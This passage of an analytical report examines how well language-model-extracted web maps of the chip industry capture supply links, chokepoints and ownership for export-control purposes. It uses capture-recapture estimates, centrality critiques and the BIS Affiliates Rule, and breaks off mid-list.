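| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 72% |
| 98% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.2% (12 relations) |

A 90% threshold would be good enough for a list of leads to investigate. For a decision such as refusing an export licence, no usable threshold comes close to certainty, so an official would have to read the page behind each link. Even that would not catch a page that is itself false. Duran and colleagues had to block three aggregator websites that had produced fabricated relations.

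## How many links are missing, and which ones?

Köse and colleagues measured a recall of 0.70, but only on pages their model read. That figure excludes links on pages the filters removed and links that no company ever put on a page. Coverage, the share of all links in the industry that a map contains, must therefore be much lower than 70%. Measuring it directly would require a complete list of links, but two incomplete lists are enough for a rough estimate.

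### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method called capture-recapture. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If they later catch another 100 and find marks on 20, the first catch probably held about 20% of the fish, so the lake has about 500. The method also works with lists of events. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* applied it to killings by American police in 2015, by comparing official death records with a list based on news reports.

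If one list has n₁ entries, the other has n₂, and m entries are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Köse and colleagues did not make this calculation for chip firms, but their comparison with S&P Capital IQ supplies the numbers for the 493 firms in both sources:

N = 3,031 × 1,692 ÷ 380 ≈ 13,500

By this estimate, the web map contains about 13% of the supply links among these firms and S&P contains about 22%. Together they contain 4,343 distinct links, roughly a third of the total, and about 9,200 links are in neither.

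With coverage that low, a link's absence from the map is only weak evidence that the link doesn't exist. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that one firm supplies another, then finds no such link in the map. If the map contains 13% of real links, the chance falls only to 47%.

Missing links also create false chokepoints. Suppose a factory buys a part from two suppliers, and each link has an independent 13% chance of being in the map. The map will omit both links about three times in four. In 93% of the remaining cases, it will include only one, and the part will appear to have a single source.

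### How far to trust the estimate

If random variation were the only source of error, the total would be between about 12,400 and 14,600. That range is misleadingly narrow because the formula's assumptions affect the estimate much more than random variation does.

The main assumption is that a link's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. If links on one list are more likely to be on the other, the estimate is too low, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains for registers of workplace deaths. That is probably the case here, because S&P's staff and the language model may have used the same announcements, and famous companies get more coverage everywhere. If a link in S&P were twice as likely to be in the web map as a link outside S&P, the total would be about 24,000 links and the web map would hold 7% of them.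 If it were three times as likely, the total would be about 34,000 and the share 5%.

Some of this effect disappears if the calculation treats the well-connected core and the periphery separately:

| Firms joined by the link | S&P links | Web links | In both | Estimated total | Share in the web map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the core | 1,498 | 552 | 221 | 3,700 | 15% |
| One in each | 1,086 | 790 | 119 | 7,200 | 11% |
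| Both in the periphery | 447 | 350 | 40 | 3,900 | 9% |

The three totals add up to about 14,900, a tenth more than the single estimate. Coverage seems to be worst in the periphery. The difference in coverage may be smaller than it looks, though, because Köse and colleagues identified the core from the web network, so firms with many web links were more likely to be counted as core.

Other errors make the estimated total too high. False links lengthen a list but seldom match anything on the other one. If 88% of the web links are right, including all the matched ones, the total falls to about 11,900. The web map's share stays at 13%, because the false links had inflated its list and the total in the same proportion. Failed name matches also inflate the total. If 70 more of the chip links were on both lists under different company names, the total would be about 11,400. *Adult mortality before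 and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic* warns that in lists of deaths in Yemen, where many people share a name, missed matches make the estimate too high and wrong matches make it too low.

The web network also mislabels some links, recording a partnership where S&P records a sale. If we count web links of every kind and ignore direction, the two sources share 587 firms, and the web network contains 682 of S&P's 3,253 linked pairs, or about 21%. Only 13% of S&P's pairs appear in it as supply links in the right direction.

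The two lists also cover different periods, 1996 to 2026 for S&P and 2015 to 2025 for the web data, and Köse and colleagues pooled all the years. The 13,500 is therefore an estimate of links that existed at some time, and is probably well above the number active on any one day. S&P could also include links that ended before 2015 and were unlikely to appear on a later web page, which would make the estimate too high too.

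A more basic objection is that every capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption about the cases nobody saw, and the data can't be used to test it. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out that models that fit the same data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise against publishing any estimate when no suitable assumption is available.

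By that standard, 13,500 isn't reliable enough to quote as a count of chip-industry links. But we can put an upper limit on the web map's coverage without the assumption, because the two lists together contain 4,343 different links. If those links are real and the names were matched correctly, the web map contains at most 39% of all links, even if no others exist. Its share seems much more likely to be between 5% and 20%.

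These findings cover only the 493 firms prominent enough to appear in both sources. Köse and colleagues began with 21,245 candidate firms. If each had just ten suppliers among the others, there would be about 212,000 supply links, and the web network's 3,407 would be less than 2% of them.

### What complete records look like

Tax records offer a separate check on how much is missing. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2026), in *Firm-level production networks*, compared FactSet's commercial data with value-added tax records from Ecuador and Hungary, where firms have to report domestic purchases of practically any size. In the complete tax records, the average firm has about 40 suppliers. It also has about 40 customers, because every link has one of each. In FactSet the average is 2.4. (Mungo and Moran's figure of about 11, also from FactSet, was for a much smaller group of large companies.)

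Hungary is especially useful because its tax office changed the reporting rules. Until mid-2018, most firms had to report only purchases above roughly $10,000. The tax office then lowered the threshold to about $1,000 and removed it in mid-2020. The average number of suppliers per firm in the data rose from 3.0 in 2015 to 6.8 in 2019 and 37.9 in 2021, mostly because links that had been too small to report were now included.

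That is partly reassuring, since a regulator doesn't need to know where a chip factory buys its office supplies. But ignoring all small purchases would be unwise. A Chinese factory's trial order from a new parts maker might cost very little, yet it could be the first sign that a control point is weakening.

The web network has 3,407 supply links among 999 firms, an average of 3.4 suppliers each, and in this it resembles the incomplete datasets. Köse and colleagues make the same comparison with tax data and conclude that they found only a small subset of the full network, because most links are never publicly declared.

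However, a whole economy isn't directly comparable with one industry. A Hungarian firm's 40 suppliers include its electricity company, accountant and cleaners, while the web network counts only chip firms, so 40 is too high a target. On the other hand, the tax data leave out imports and exports, which are central to chipmaking, and cover mostly small businesses. Bacilieri and colleagues found that a firm with ten times the purchases of another has about 2.6 to 2.8 times as many suppliers, so a large chipmaker should have far more than the average.

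Industry accounts for only 9% to 20% of the variation in firms' numbers of suppliers and customers, even with detailed industry codes. But manufacturers in both countries have many more suppliers than customers, which suggests that chip firms have more supplier links than customer links for a map to miss.

The estimate of 13,500 links averages about 27 suppliers per firm across the 493 firms. This is at least the same order of magnitude as the figure in the tax data, although the estimate counts only suppliers within the group and adds up links from many years.

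Missing links also change the shape of a network, and some properties suffer more than others:

| Property | Ecuador 2015 (complete) | Hungary 2021 (complete) | Hungary 2015 (large purchases only) | FactSet 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of suppliers | 39.1 | 37.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Average number of steps between two firms | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| How often two partners of a firm are also linked | 28% | 20% | 13% | 3% |
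| Tail exponent, suppliers | 2.38 | 2.69 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Tail exponent, customers | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 2.39 |

The tail exponent, γ, describes how rare very well-connected firms are. Among the best-connected firms, the share with more than k links is roughly proportional to k to the power −γ. Firms with ten times as many customers are therefore about 32 times rarer if γ is 1.5, and about 316 times rarer if it is 2.5. In complete data, then, a few firms sell to very many customers, but no firm buys from nearly as many suppliers.

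Incomplete data makes two firms look much further apart than they are, because the more direct links between them are missing. A web-extracted map would probably exaggerate distances in the same way, so an official should not be much reassured to find an American toolmaker five steps from a banned factory.

Bacilieri and colleagues list the exponent for customers among the properties that missing data do not bias. The Hungarian figures fit this, since the exponent barely changed when the tax threshold disappeared. But FactSet's exponent is 2.39, far from the 1.4 to 1.6 in complete records. The exponent seems robust to a tax threshold, which removes small purchases, but not to the way commercial databases gather links. A map built from company websites has more in common with FactSet than with tax records.

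Bacilieri and colleagues can predict a country's average number of links fairly well from its reporting threshold, so they can also estimate what Spain or Estonia would report without one. This simple correction doesn't work for links taken from websites, because companies don't apply a threshold when they choose which customers to name there. A company may name a famous customer that buys very little and leave out its largest one.

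### Links that come and go

Even a complete map would soon go out of date. Reisch, Borsos and Thurner followed the Hungarian tax data month by month in *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level* (2025). On average, 55% of the supply links in one year were gone the next, and new links more than replaced them. About a quarter of the firms left the network each year. They estimated a link's half-life at 13 months.

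These rates come from 2015 to 2017, when the reporting threshold was high, so small one-off purchases don't fully explain them. But the threshold may exaggerate the turnover. If a customer's purchases fell from $11,000 to $9,000, the link would disappear from the data even though the two firms still traded. Similarly, a chip factory might buy a lithography machine one year and none the next, but still depend on the machine's maker for service and parts.

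Important links last longer. Reisch and colleagues found that 97.9% of links in a more stable part of the network survived from one month to the next, or about 78% over a year. For the links with the highest transaction values, monthly survival was 98.8%, or about 87% over a year. At that rate, about a third of them would disappear over three years.

Chip firms may be slower to switch suppliers than the average Hungarian business, since qualifying a new one can take months. Turnover still adds errors to a web-extracted map, because old pages list links that have ended and new links are missing until someone writes about them.

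### Missing companies

A map that omits a company also omits all of that company's links. Qi and colleagues tested their gap-guided search against a list of 195 known makers of chip equipment, which they compiled from trade association members, industry rankings, exhibition directories and other sources. The search found 19 of them, or 9.7%.

The search covered only 144 pages, but more pages from the same kinds of sources might not have helped much. Simpler crawlers found between 18 and 20 of the known makers with 213 pages. The search itself had found 19 by the second of its five rounds, and the last three rounds raised the total number of companies from 71 to 115 without adding another known maker.

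The true result may be somewhat better. Qi and colleagues call their list approximate, so some of the other 96 names could be equipment makers missing from the list. They also matched companies by the text of their names, which would count a maker as missing if it appeared under a different name. Reading errors explain only a small part of the shortfall. On ten pages that an annotator checked exhaustively, the model extracted 78% of the companies and other entries, and 62% of the relations between them.

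Missing companies have a disproportionate effect on links because a link can be mapped only if both of its companies are found. If each company had an independent 9.7% chance of being found, the map would include both companies for less than 1% of links. Köse and colleagues avoid the most severe losses by starting from the Orbis database instead of a few dozen web addresses. But Orbis over-represents large firms and covers some countries better than others, and they suspect this bias could matter more than the gaps in the web archive.

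Qi and colleagues also tried to estimate their own coverage, using a variant of capture-recapture that ecologists developed for counting species. It relies on how many items turned up exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂). If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all:

N = items found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 664 + 587² ÷ (2 × 51) ≈ 4,042

This would mean the search had found 16% of what there was to find, but the paper's other figures give little reason for confidence in that number. The 95% interval for the same total runs from 469 to 1,035, which excludes the estimate itself, and its lower end is below the 664 items already found. A curve fitted to the pace of discovery gives a total of 1,136. All three figures count products, sectors and places as well as companies. A regulator given this kind of coverage score by a software vendor should also ask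 for a test against a list of known firms.

### Which links firms publish

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the missing links are not a random sample, so a regulator may be wrong to treat the map as a small but representative picture of the industry.

Companies advertise their customers to look credible, so they have most reason to name well-known ones. A supplier to a sanctioned company has reason not to name that customer. A map built from company websites should therefore overrepresent links to famous firms and underrepresent links to sensitive ones.

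The comparison with S&P loosely fits the first half of that prediction. The web network has more customers than S&P does for the chip designer Arm, which has an obvious interest in showing how many companies license its processor cores. But it has fewer for Samsung. Across all 493 firms, the correlation between the two sources is 0.55 for a firm's number of suppliers and 0.48 for its number of customers. Ranking the firms by number of suppliers would therefore give noticeably different results depending on the source.

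Formal disclosures also miss many links. For Chinese listed companies, Fukada and Mizuno found 9.3 times as many relations through web searches as in CSMAR, a database compiled from annual reports. Some of the extra relations are partnerships or ties within a corporate group, and nobody has measured how many are false. But even if only one in four were real, the web search would have found more than twice as many as the database. The gap is unsurprising because these companies typically report few partners.

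Politics may affect what firms publish, too. Köse and colleagues found that links between Chinese firms and American partners collapsed in 2024 and 2025, which they attribute to trade restrictions. Much of that decline is surely real, but the restrictions also give firms on both sides a reason to stop mentioning each other, and a deleted page looks the same as a cancelled contract in a web map. Köse and colleagues also suggest that firms may have changed how they reported relationships during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Customs data for the same years would help to separate declines in trade from changes in what firms published.

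### Sites that block crawlers

Some pages are public but closed to the software that builds these maps. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most popular websites in August and September 2025 and found that 9.5% disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, the source of the archive that Köse and colleagues used, while 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's main crawler. Fewer sites disallowed crawlers that fetch a page in response to a user's question, with 6.5% disallowing OpenAI's.

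Blocking has also become easier. Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Between then and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Google's.

None of these figures is specific to chip firms, whose rate could well be lower, since a valve maker wants buyers to find its catalogue, while news outlets have content to protect. Qi and colleagues met little resistance when they crawled industry directories and equipment makers' sites. They discarded fewer than 5% of pages because the text loaded only in a browser, and they resolved occasional complaints about too many requests by slowing down.

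The trend toward blocking the archive is a bigger concern for maps that track change. If a supplier's site starts blocking the archive in 2026, every link that only this supplier published will drop out of later snapshots. Map maintainers should record which sites blocked access in each round, so that users don't mistake a blocked site for one that disclosed no links.

### Two links that stayed off the web

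The links that matter most to export enforcement are the ones somebody has a reason to hide. Two well-known cases suggest how well a web-extracted map would have captured them.

In October 2024, Reuters reported that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a chip made by TSMC, although US rules bar TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. The chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said publicly that it had no direct or indirect business with Huawei, but the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

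A physical inspection of the product revealed the connection to Huawei, and no public page is known to have shown it earlier. At best, a web map could have contained the first step, from TSMC to Sophgo, which looked like an ordinary sale. A language model that read Sophgo's statement correctly would have answered that Sophgo had "no relation" to Huawei.

The second case is less settled. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Singapore's police were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diverted chips, and the investigations alone do not establish that Megaspeed is guilty.

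The seller knew about this sale, and the dispute was over who used the computers afterwards and where. A web page naming Megaspeed as an Nvidia customer would not have answered that. It could still have been a useful lead if the map had also included the company's Chinese origins, because a young firm with that background and such large orders is worth a closer look.

Nvidia has sales records that no outsider can see, so a map made from public pages is unlikely to do better than Nvidia at finding where its chips went.

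Capture-recapture also can't estimate how many links both firms keep out of their filings, press releases and websites. The method estimates how many links are missing from both lists by assuming that each link could have been found. Links that both firms keep out of public sources have almost no chance of being on either list, so the estimate of 13,500 leaves out nearly all of them.

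## Can a network measure identify a control point?

Köse and colleagues also looked for bottlenecks in their network by scoring firms with centrality measures, which are formulas for how important each point is. They consider one of these measures, betweenness, a good indicator of how much of a bottleneck a company is. If they are right, a regulator could find chokepoints by computer and would then only have to check which government has power over each one.

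### Three measures and a five-firm chain

Degree is the number of links a firm has. Closeness measures how few steps separate a firm from all the others: divide the number of other firms by the total number of steps to them. Betweenness is how often a firm lies on the shortest paths between other firms. For a firm v it is

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) ÷ σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from firm s to firm t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers every pair of firms other than v.

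Suppose a lens maker supplies a scanner maker, which supplies a foundry, which makes chips for two designers. Nobody else makes the lenses, the scanners or the chips.

| Firm | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness (links treated as two-way) | Firms downstream that need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens maker | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Scanner maker | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Foundry | 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Each chip designer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

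The foundry scores 4 for betweenness because it lies on the paths from the lens maker and the scanner maker to each of the two designers. The lens maker scores zero, the same as a designer, because it is at the start of the chain, so no path between other firms runs through it. It also has the lowest closeness of the five firms, yet all the output depends on it.

The lens maker's betweenness score depends on how far up the supply chain the map extends. Adding the company that sells it glass raises the score from 0 to 4, although the lens maker is no harder to replace than before. The web-extracted chip network probably covers raw materials poorly, so it could underrate firms near the top of the chain.

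Betweenness also treats different products as alternative routes. Suppose the lens maker starts supplying an etching-machine maker that also sells to the foundry. Half the shortest paths from the lens maker now run through the new firm, and the scanner maker's score falls from 3 to 1.5. But the scanner maker is as critical as before, because the foundry needs both machines and can't print circuits with an etching machine.

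Counting the firms downstream would put the lens maker first, but it can rank an easily replaced supplier even higher. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* calls these downstream firms an organisation's "descendants" and treats them as a source of its influence. A cleaning company that works for the lens maker would have five descendants, one more than the lens maker, even though the lens maker could replace the cleaning company in a week.

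### Trends among chip firms

Köse and colleagues found that Nvidia's betweenness rose strikingly, particularly from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. TSMC's has risen since 2020, while Intel's and Arm's have fallen. Closeness rose for most of the leading firms, especially Nvidia. They take these results as confirmation that Nvidia has risen to a central position among suppliers.

The trends are what anyone following the industry would expect, which is some evidence that the network contains real information. It is much weaker evidence that betweenness can be used to find chokepoints, because Nvidia's importance was clear without a network, and a firm can gain links without becoming harder to replace. ASML has 100% of the EUV lithography market in Akimitsu's figures because it has no rivals there, and new customers or partners could not raise that share. The timing is also imprecise,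 because the curves for individual firms are three-year rolling averages.

Köse and colleagues report that both betweenness and closeness fell in most regions during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. This is the most puzzling result, because one might expect a shortage to make firms more dependent on a few bottlenecks. Köse and colleagues say the reasons are unclear. One possibility they raise is that the shortage disrupted hierarchical production structures and spread centrality more evenly across firms.

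That explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic well, because the regional figures are averages. In any network, the betweenness scores of all firms add up to

Σ b(v) = Σ (dₛₜ − 1)

where dₛₜ is the number of steps from s to t, and the sum on the right covers every pair with a path between them. In the five-firm chain both sides equal 7. The average therefore depends on how many pairs have a path and how long the paths are. If centrality had merely become more even, the average over all firms would have stayed the same.

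Lost links could explain the fall more simply. If the link from the scanner maker to the foundry disappears from the map, every betweenness score in the chain drops to zero, and closeness falls too because fewer firms can reach one another. In a denser network, losing a link could raise or lower scores, since it can also force paths onto longer routes.

It is also unclear how reliable the reported fall is. Elsewhere in the paper, Köse and colleagues describe betweenness as fairly stable in most countries after 2020. They also report that closeness was lowest around 2020 and that American closeness rose from 2021.

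### How many links disappeared?

The abstract of the paper gives a temporary 9% decline in links during the 2022 chip shortage. The yearly counts in the text, which merge multiple links in the same direction between two firms, give other figures:

| Year | Links | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,373 | – |
| 2020 | 3,158 | −6% |
| 2022 | 2,996 | −11% |
| 2024 | 3,340 | −1% |

The number of links in 2022 was 11% below the 2019 peak and 5% below the 2020 count. The text gives no count for 2021. A 9% fall between 2021 and 2022 would require about 3,290 links in 2021, more than in 2020, but the text describes a decline that continued from 2020 to 2022. The 9% may instead come from counting each kind of link separately, for which the text gives totals only for 2015 and 2024. Until the researchers publish the full series, the safest summary is that links fell by between 5% and 11%, depending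 on the starting year. More than half of the fall from the peak had already happened by 2020, when the pandemic first cut demand for chips.

### Rival explanations

Changes in what firms publish, or in what the researchers collected, could produce some of these trends without any change in who supplies whom.

Partnership announcements are the most serious concern about Nvidia's ranking. Köse and colleagues calculated centrality on the combined network, where fewer than half the links are supply links and partnerships run both ways. Two-way links can change a ranking. Suppose one designer in the five-firm chain gains three customers. Its betweenness rises from 0 to 9, and the foundry's is now 10. If the model labels the three customers as partners, the designer also lies on the paths between them, and its score is 15, higher than that of the only foundry that can make its chips.

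Some of Nvidia's rise could be publicity, since many companies had a reason to advertise a partnership with it after ChatGPT's release. Recalculating the trend from supply links alone would show how much. Partnerships don't explain the shortage well, however, because Köse and colleagues attribute most of the drop between 2021 and 2022 to supply links.

TSMC's trend has a different weakness. TSMC's site is missing from the web archive, so the only TSMC pages in the data are press releases and news. Its betweenness score therefore depends partly on how many of these it published each year and how many stayed online. Other companies' pages that mention TSMC did come from the archive. The trend would be much more convincing if TSMC's betweenness still rose with its own pages left out.

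The archive's coverage also varies from year to year. Köse and colleagues blame this for the network's small size in 2015 and 2016, and say they use only later years for their analysis, but their country averages start in 2015. Their filter for stable coverage doesn't solve the problem, because it checks only whether a website appears in a given year, not how many of its pages the archive saved.

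A general change in coverage would affect most firms in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why Nvidia rose while Intel and Arm fell. But it could explain the 5% to 11% fall in links, which is small enough to result from the archive saving fewer pages in 2022. Just relaxing the rule on stable sites changed the number of hyperlink connections by 11.6%. Repeating the count with only pages that the archive saved every year would help settle this.

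### Central or just visible?

In Fukada and Mizuno's network of Chinese companies, a firm's score depends strongly on the sources. Huawei has 1,610 links when they include every type of website, but 260 when they use only company sites. It ranks first either way, which they take as a sign that its position isn't just a product of unreliable sources.

Below Huawei, the ranking depends heavily on which sources are used. The next three firms are the carmaker BYD, the property company China Vanke and China Mobile when all sources are included, but the oil company CNPC, China Railway and China Vanke when only company sites are. Only four firms are in both top tens. No firm in either top ten is in the top ten of CSMAR, the database built from annual reports, where State Grid leads with 29 links.

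Fukada and Mizuno call this a visibility bias. Consumer brands and companies that make many announcements, such as BYD, Tencent and Xiaomi, rank high when the data include blogs and trade media, while data from company sites favour firms with more official or institutional records. Neither list measures how hard a firm is to replace. A property developer is near the top of both because it has many business partners, but an obscure photoresist maker with three links could still stop a chip factory.

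Where a search starts has a similar effect. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* ranks the most central organisations in AI and looks for chokepoints among them. Its searches started from 36 companies and institutes that provide AI models, including Nvidia and Huawei but not TSMC or ASML. The researchers acknowledge that coverage is densest around large model providers. Nvidia would therefore have an advantage over TSMC in the ranking even if both had the same number of real links.

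### How rankings hold up when links are missing

Researchers usually test how missing data affects a ranking by deleting part of a complete network and comparing the new ranking with the old one. *On Rich Clubs of Path-Based Centralities in Networks* (2018) deleted between 1% and 8% of links at random and compared the 50 points (such as firms or people) with the highest betweenness or closeness before and after. The top 50 changed little in networks whose central points are closely linked to one another, forming a "rich club", but in other networks losing even a few links changed it substantially.

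Betweenness seems especially fragile. *Reliability of rank order in sampled networks* found that closeness rankings are relatively tolerant of missing data, while betweenness rankings become less reliable in networks made up of distinct clusters. A plausible reason is that a point linking two clusters gets its high score from very few links. The chip industry could well have such clusters, for example around Chinese and American firms, and the links between them matter most for export controls. *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs* (2014) proposed an alternative, "stable betweenness", to address this fragility and tested it on networks with random noise.

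These results are hard to apply to web-extracted maps, which probably contain only 5% to 20% of supply links. Losing 80% or more of the links is far outside the range of the rich-club experiment, and the missing links aren't random. Web maps also contain false links. Platig, Ott and Girvan (2013), in *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, modelled false and missing links together and worked out their effect on degree and betweenness, but they assumed that errors occur at random, which isn't true when a supplier hides its sanctioned customers.

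The comparison with S&P Capital IQ is more direct evidence for chip firms. Köse and colleagues ranked the 493 firms that appear in both datasets, and the two datasets' rankings had a correlation of only 0.38 by number of suppliers and 0.40 by number of customers. These counts depend only on a firm's own links, whereas betweenness depends on links throughout the network, so the datasets would probably agree even less on betweenness rankings.

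### Simulating a firm's failure

A better approach is to ask what would stop if a firm did. Christian Diem, who also worked on the web-extracted chip network, developed a measure of this kind, the economic systemic risk index. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, applied it to 91,595 Hungarian companies, using the value of each sale from tax records. For each company, a simulation runs through these steps:

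1. Set the company's output to zero.
2. Reduce its customers' output. A manufacturer can produce only as much as its scarcest essential input allows, so losing half its wafers halves its output. Losing a non-essential input, such as consulting, does damage only in proportion to its cost.
3. Reduce its suppliers' output in proportion to the sales they have lost.
4. Repeat the last two steps for the customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers, until output levels stop changing by more than one percentage point.

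The index for company i is the share of all output that is lost:

ESRIᵢ = Σ (sⱼ ÷ S) × (1 − hⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the sales of company j, S is the total sales of all companies, and hⱼ is the fraction of company j's output that remains.

In the five-firm chain, the lens maker scores 1, the maximum, because its failure stops every firm. The scanner maker and the foundry also score 1. If each designer buys half of the foundry's chips, each scores 0.5. This ranking is much more useful to a regulator than one based on betweenness.

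The simulation also lets customers replace a supplier, which Diem and colleagues assume is easier if the supplier has a small share of its market. In their example, a supplier provides 50% of a customer's need for some input, and the supplier's output falls by 20%. The customer would lose 10% of its production if no replacement were possible. If the supplier has 10% of its market, the loss is a tenth of that, or 1%.

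In Hungary, 32 companies each had an index of about 0.23, meaning that the failure of any one of them would affect almost a quarter of the network's output. Some were large, but about a third were small firms that scored high because they were critical suppliers to the others, much like the lens maker. Twelve of the 32 companies at the top in 2016 had been replaced a year later.

### Why a web map isn't enough

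The simulation requires data on how much each customer buys, what it buys, whether it can operate without that product, and who else could supply it. Diem and colleagues observe that the existence of a link alone reveals little about how one firm's production depends on another's. The web-extracted network contains almost no information beyond the existence of links, not even the value of each sale.

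Even Hungary's tax data would be too crude for chips. They don't record the product, so Diem and colleagues assumed that each company makes one product, defined by its industry code, and that other firms with the same code can replace that company. Manufacturers of electronic components all share one code, but 56% of pairs had no types of input in common, which suggests that many of them make quite different things. If ASML shared a code with makers of other machinery and had 20% of their combined sales, the simulation would treat it as mostly replaceable. In the simulation, a foundry that lost its only source of scanners would then lose 20% of its output instead of all of it.

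The index is also poorly suited to machines because it models short-term disruption, in which a missing input quickly stops production. A foundry that can't buy new scanners can keep using its old ones as long as it has spare parts and service. Cutting off scanners mainly limits how fast the foundry can expand or move to more advanced chips, so a regulator would need a longer-term model.

### Estimating risk from partial data

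Economists have tried to fill in missing supply links with statistics. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, built an artificial American economy of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links that matched public figures on firm sizes and trade between industries. They simulated the failure of individual firms and tested whether simpler measures could predict the damage. An error of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means no better than giving every firm the average:

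| Predictor | Error if most inputs are replaceable | Error if no inputs are replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Number of customers | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Position of its industry | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Losing some small firms with few customers did great damage when inputs could not be replaced, because part of the network had no other source. The study's links are invented, so it can't identify real chokepoints, but it gives good reason to distrust a ranking by number of customers.

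Bhattathiripad and Veetil also tested a map limited to major suppliers by deleting every link worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending. The average damage from the riskiest 0.1% of firms rose about 1.8 times. The deletions removed the small suppliers that buyers had as alternatives, so the big suppliers looked more essential than they were.

Geneson, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs*, proved limits on this kind of error for a simpler score. It rates a firm by how much others spend on its products, directly and through their suppliers, and is mathematically the same as the PageRank score Google used to rank websites. If no firm's records lack more than a share δ of its spending on inputs, and labour's share of production is α, the errors in all firms' scores add up to at most

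δ(2 − δ)(1 − α) ÷ α(1 − δ)

With α at 0.5, the limit on total error is about 0.10 when 5% of spending is missing and 4.8 when 80% is missing. Because the scores sum to 1, the total error can never exceed 2, so the limit becomes useless once about 59% of spending is missing. A web map might capture a larger share of spending than of links if it tends to include the big contracts, but nobody has measured this. Geneson and colleagues also proved that if entire firms are missing, the worst-case error doesn't shrink to zero even when they are a tiny share of all firms, so leaving out a single lens maker can be enough to distort the scores.

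Two attempts to identify the riskiest firms show which data would help most. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (2024) reconstructed Ecuador's network of 60,488 firms and closely matched the true pattern of risk. *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* (Devetak and Mandel, 2026) reports that the Ecuador study identified seven of the ten riskiest firms. Devetak and Mandel tried the same for Hungary, using firms' total sales and purchases and a public table of trade between industries. They identified a little over a third of the 100 riskiest firms and almost none of the top ten.

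They attribute the gap to their reliance on public industry tables, which forced them to use broad industry categories. The better reconstructions of Ecuador had tax data on how much each firm bought from each industry. For chips, the equivalent would be a record of how much each factory buys of each type of machine and material, even without the suppliers' names. A government could collect that from a few dozen factories far more easily than it could uncover every contract in the industry.

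Even a perfect risk index would identify chokepoints rather than control points, since the lens maker would score 1 whichever government could regulate it.

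## Can ownership be mapped well enough to say who controls a firm?

Ownership helps determine which government can regulate a firm and whether an export rule covers a buyer. Many countries keep ownership registers, so ownership should be easier to map than supply. But export rules depend on exact percentages and on the company at the top of the ownership chain, and a single missing link can reverse the conclusion about whether a rule covers a buyer.

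### Stakes and votes

A company owns part of another directly if it holds the shares itself, and indirectly if it holds them through a third company. To work out its combined economic stake, an analyst multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds the results. If firm L owns 30% of a target company directly, and also owns 60% of a middle company that owns another 25% of the target, L's indirect stake is 0.60 × 25% = 15% and its combined stake is 30% + 15% = 45%.

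That figure is L's share of the target's profits, but it understates L's power. Because L owns 60% of the middle company, it can normally decide how that company votes its whole 25%. L therefore controls 55% of the votes at the target, a majority.

A shareholder can control a company while owning much less than half of its shares. If a shareholder has 40% of the votes and only 70% of all votes are cast at a meeting, it casts 57% of them. Some founders hold special shares with extra votes. If those shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder with 10% of the shares has 53% of the votes. A lender or a dominant customer may be able to choose directors without owning any shares. Even owning half of a company may not give control, since neither owner of a 50–50 joint venture can usually decide anything important alone.

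Control is therefore a matter of judgement, and an exporter with thousands of customers can't study each one's shareholder meetings. The main American rule on affiliates uses a simpler test.

### The 50% rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, maintains the Entity List. BIS traditionally applied each listing only to the named company and to branches that were not "legally distinct" from it. A separately incorporated subsidiary was not covered unless BIS listed it too, so a listed firm could set up a new company and buy through that. BIS had to keep adding such companies one by one.

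On 29 September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own at least 50%. BIS copied the threshold from the US Treasury's financial sanctions. The rule adds together stakes held by different listed parties. In one of BIS's examples, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, so the rule covers C, which faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions.

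For longer chains, the rule does not multiply percentages. It counts shares held by listed parties, and also shares held by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of their owners. Software could apply it in four steps:

1. Start with the set of companies on the Entity List.
2. For every other foreign company, add up the stakes that members of the set hold in it.
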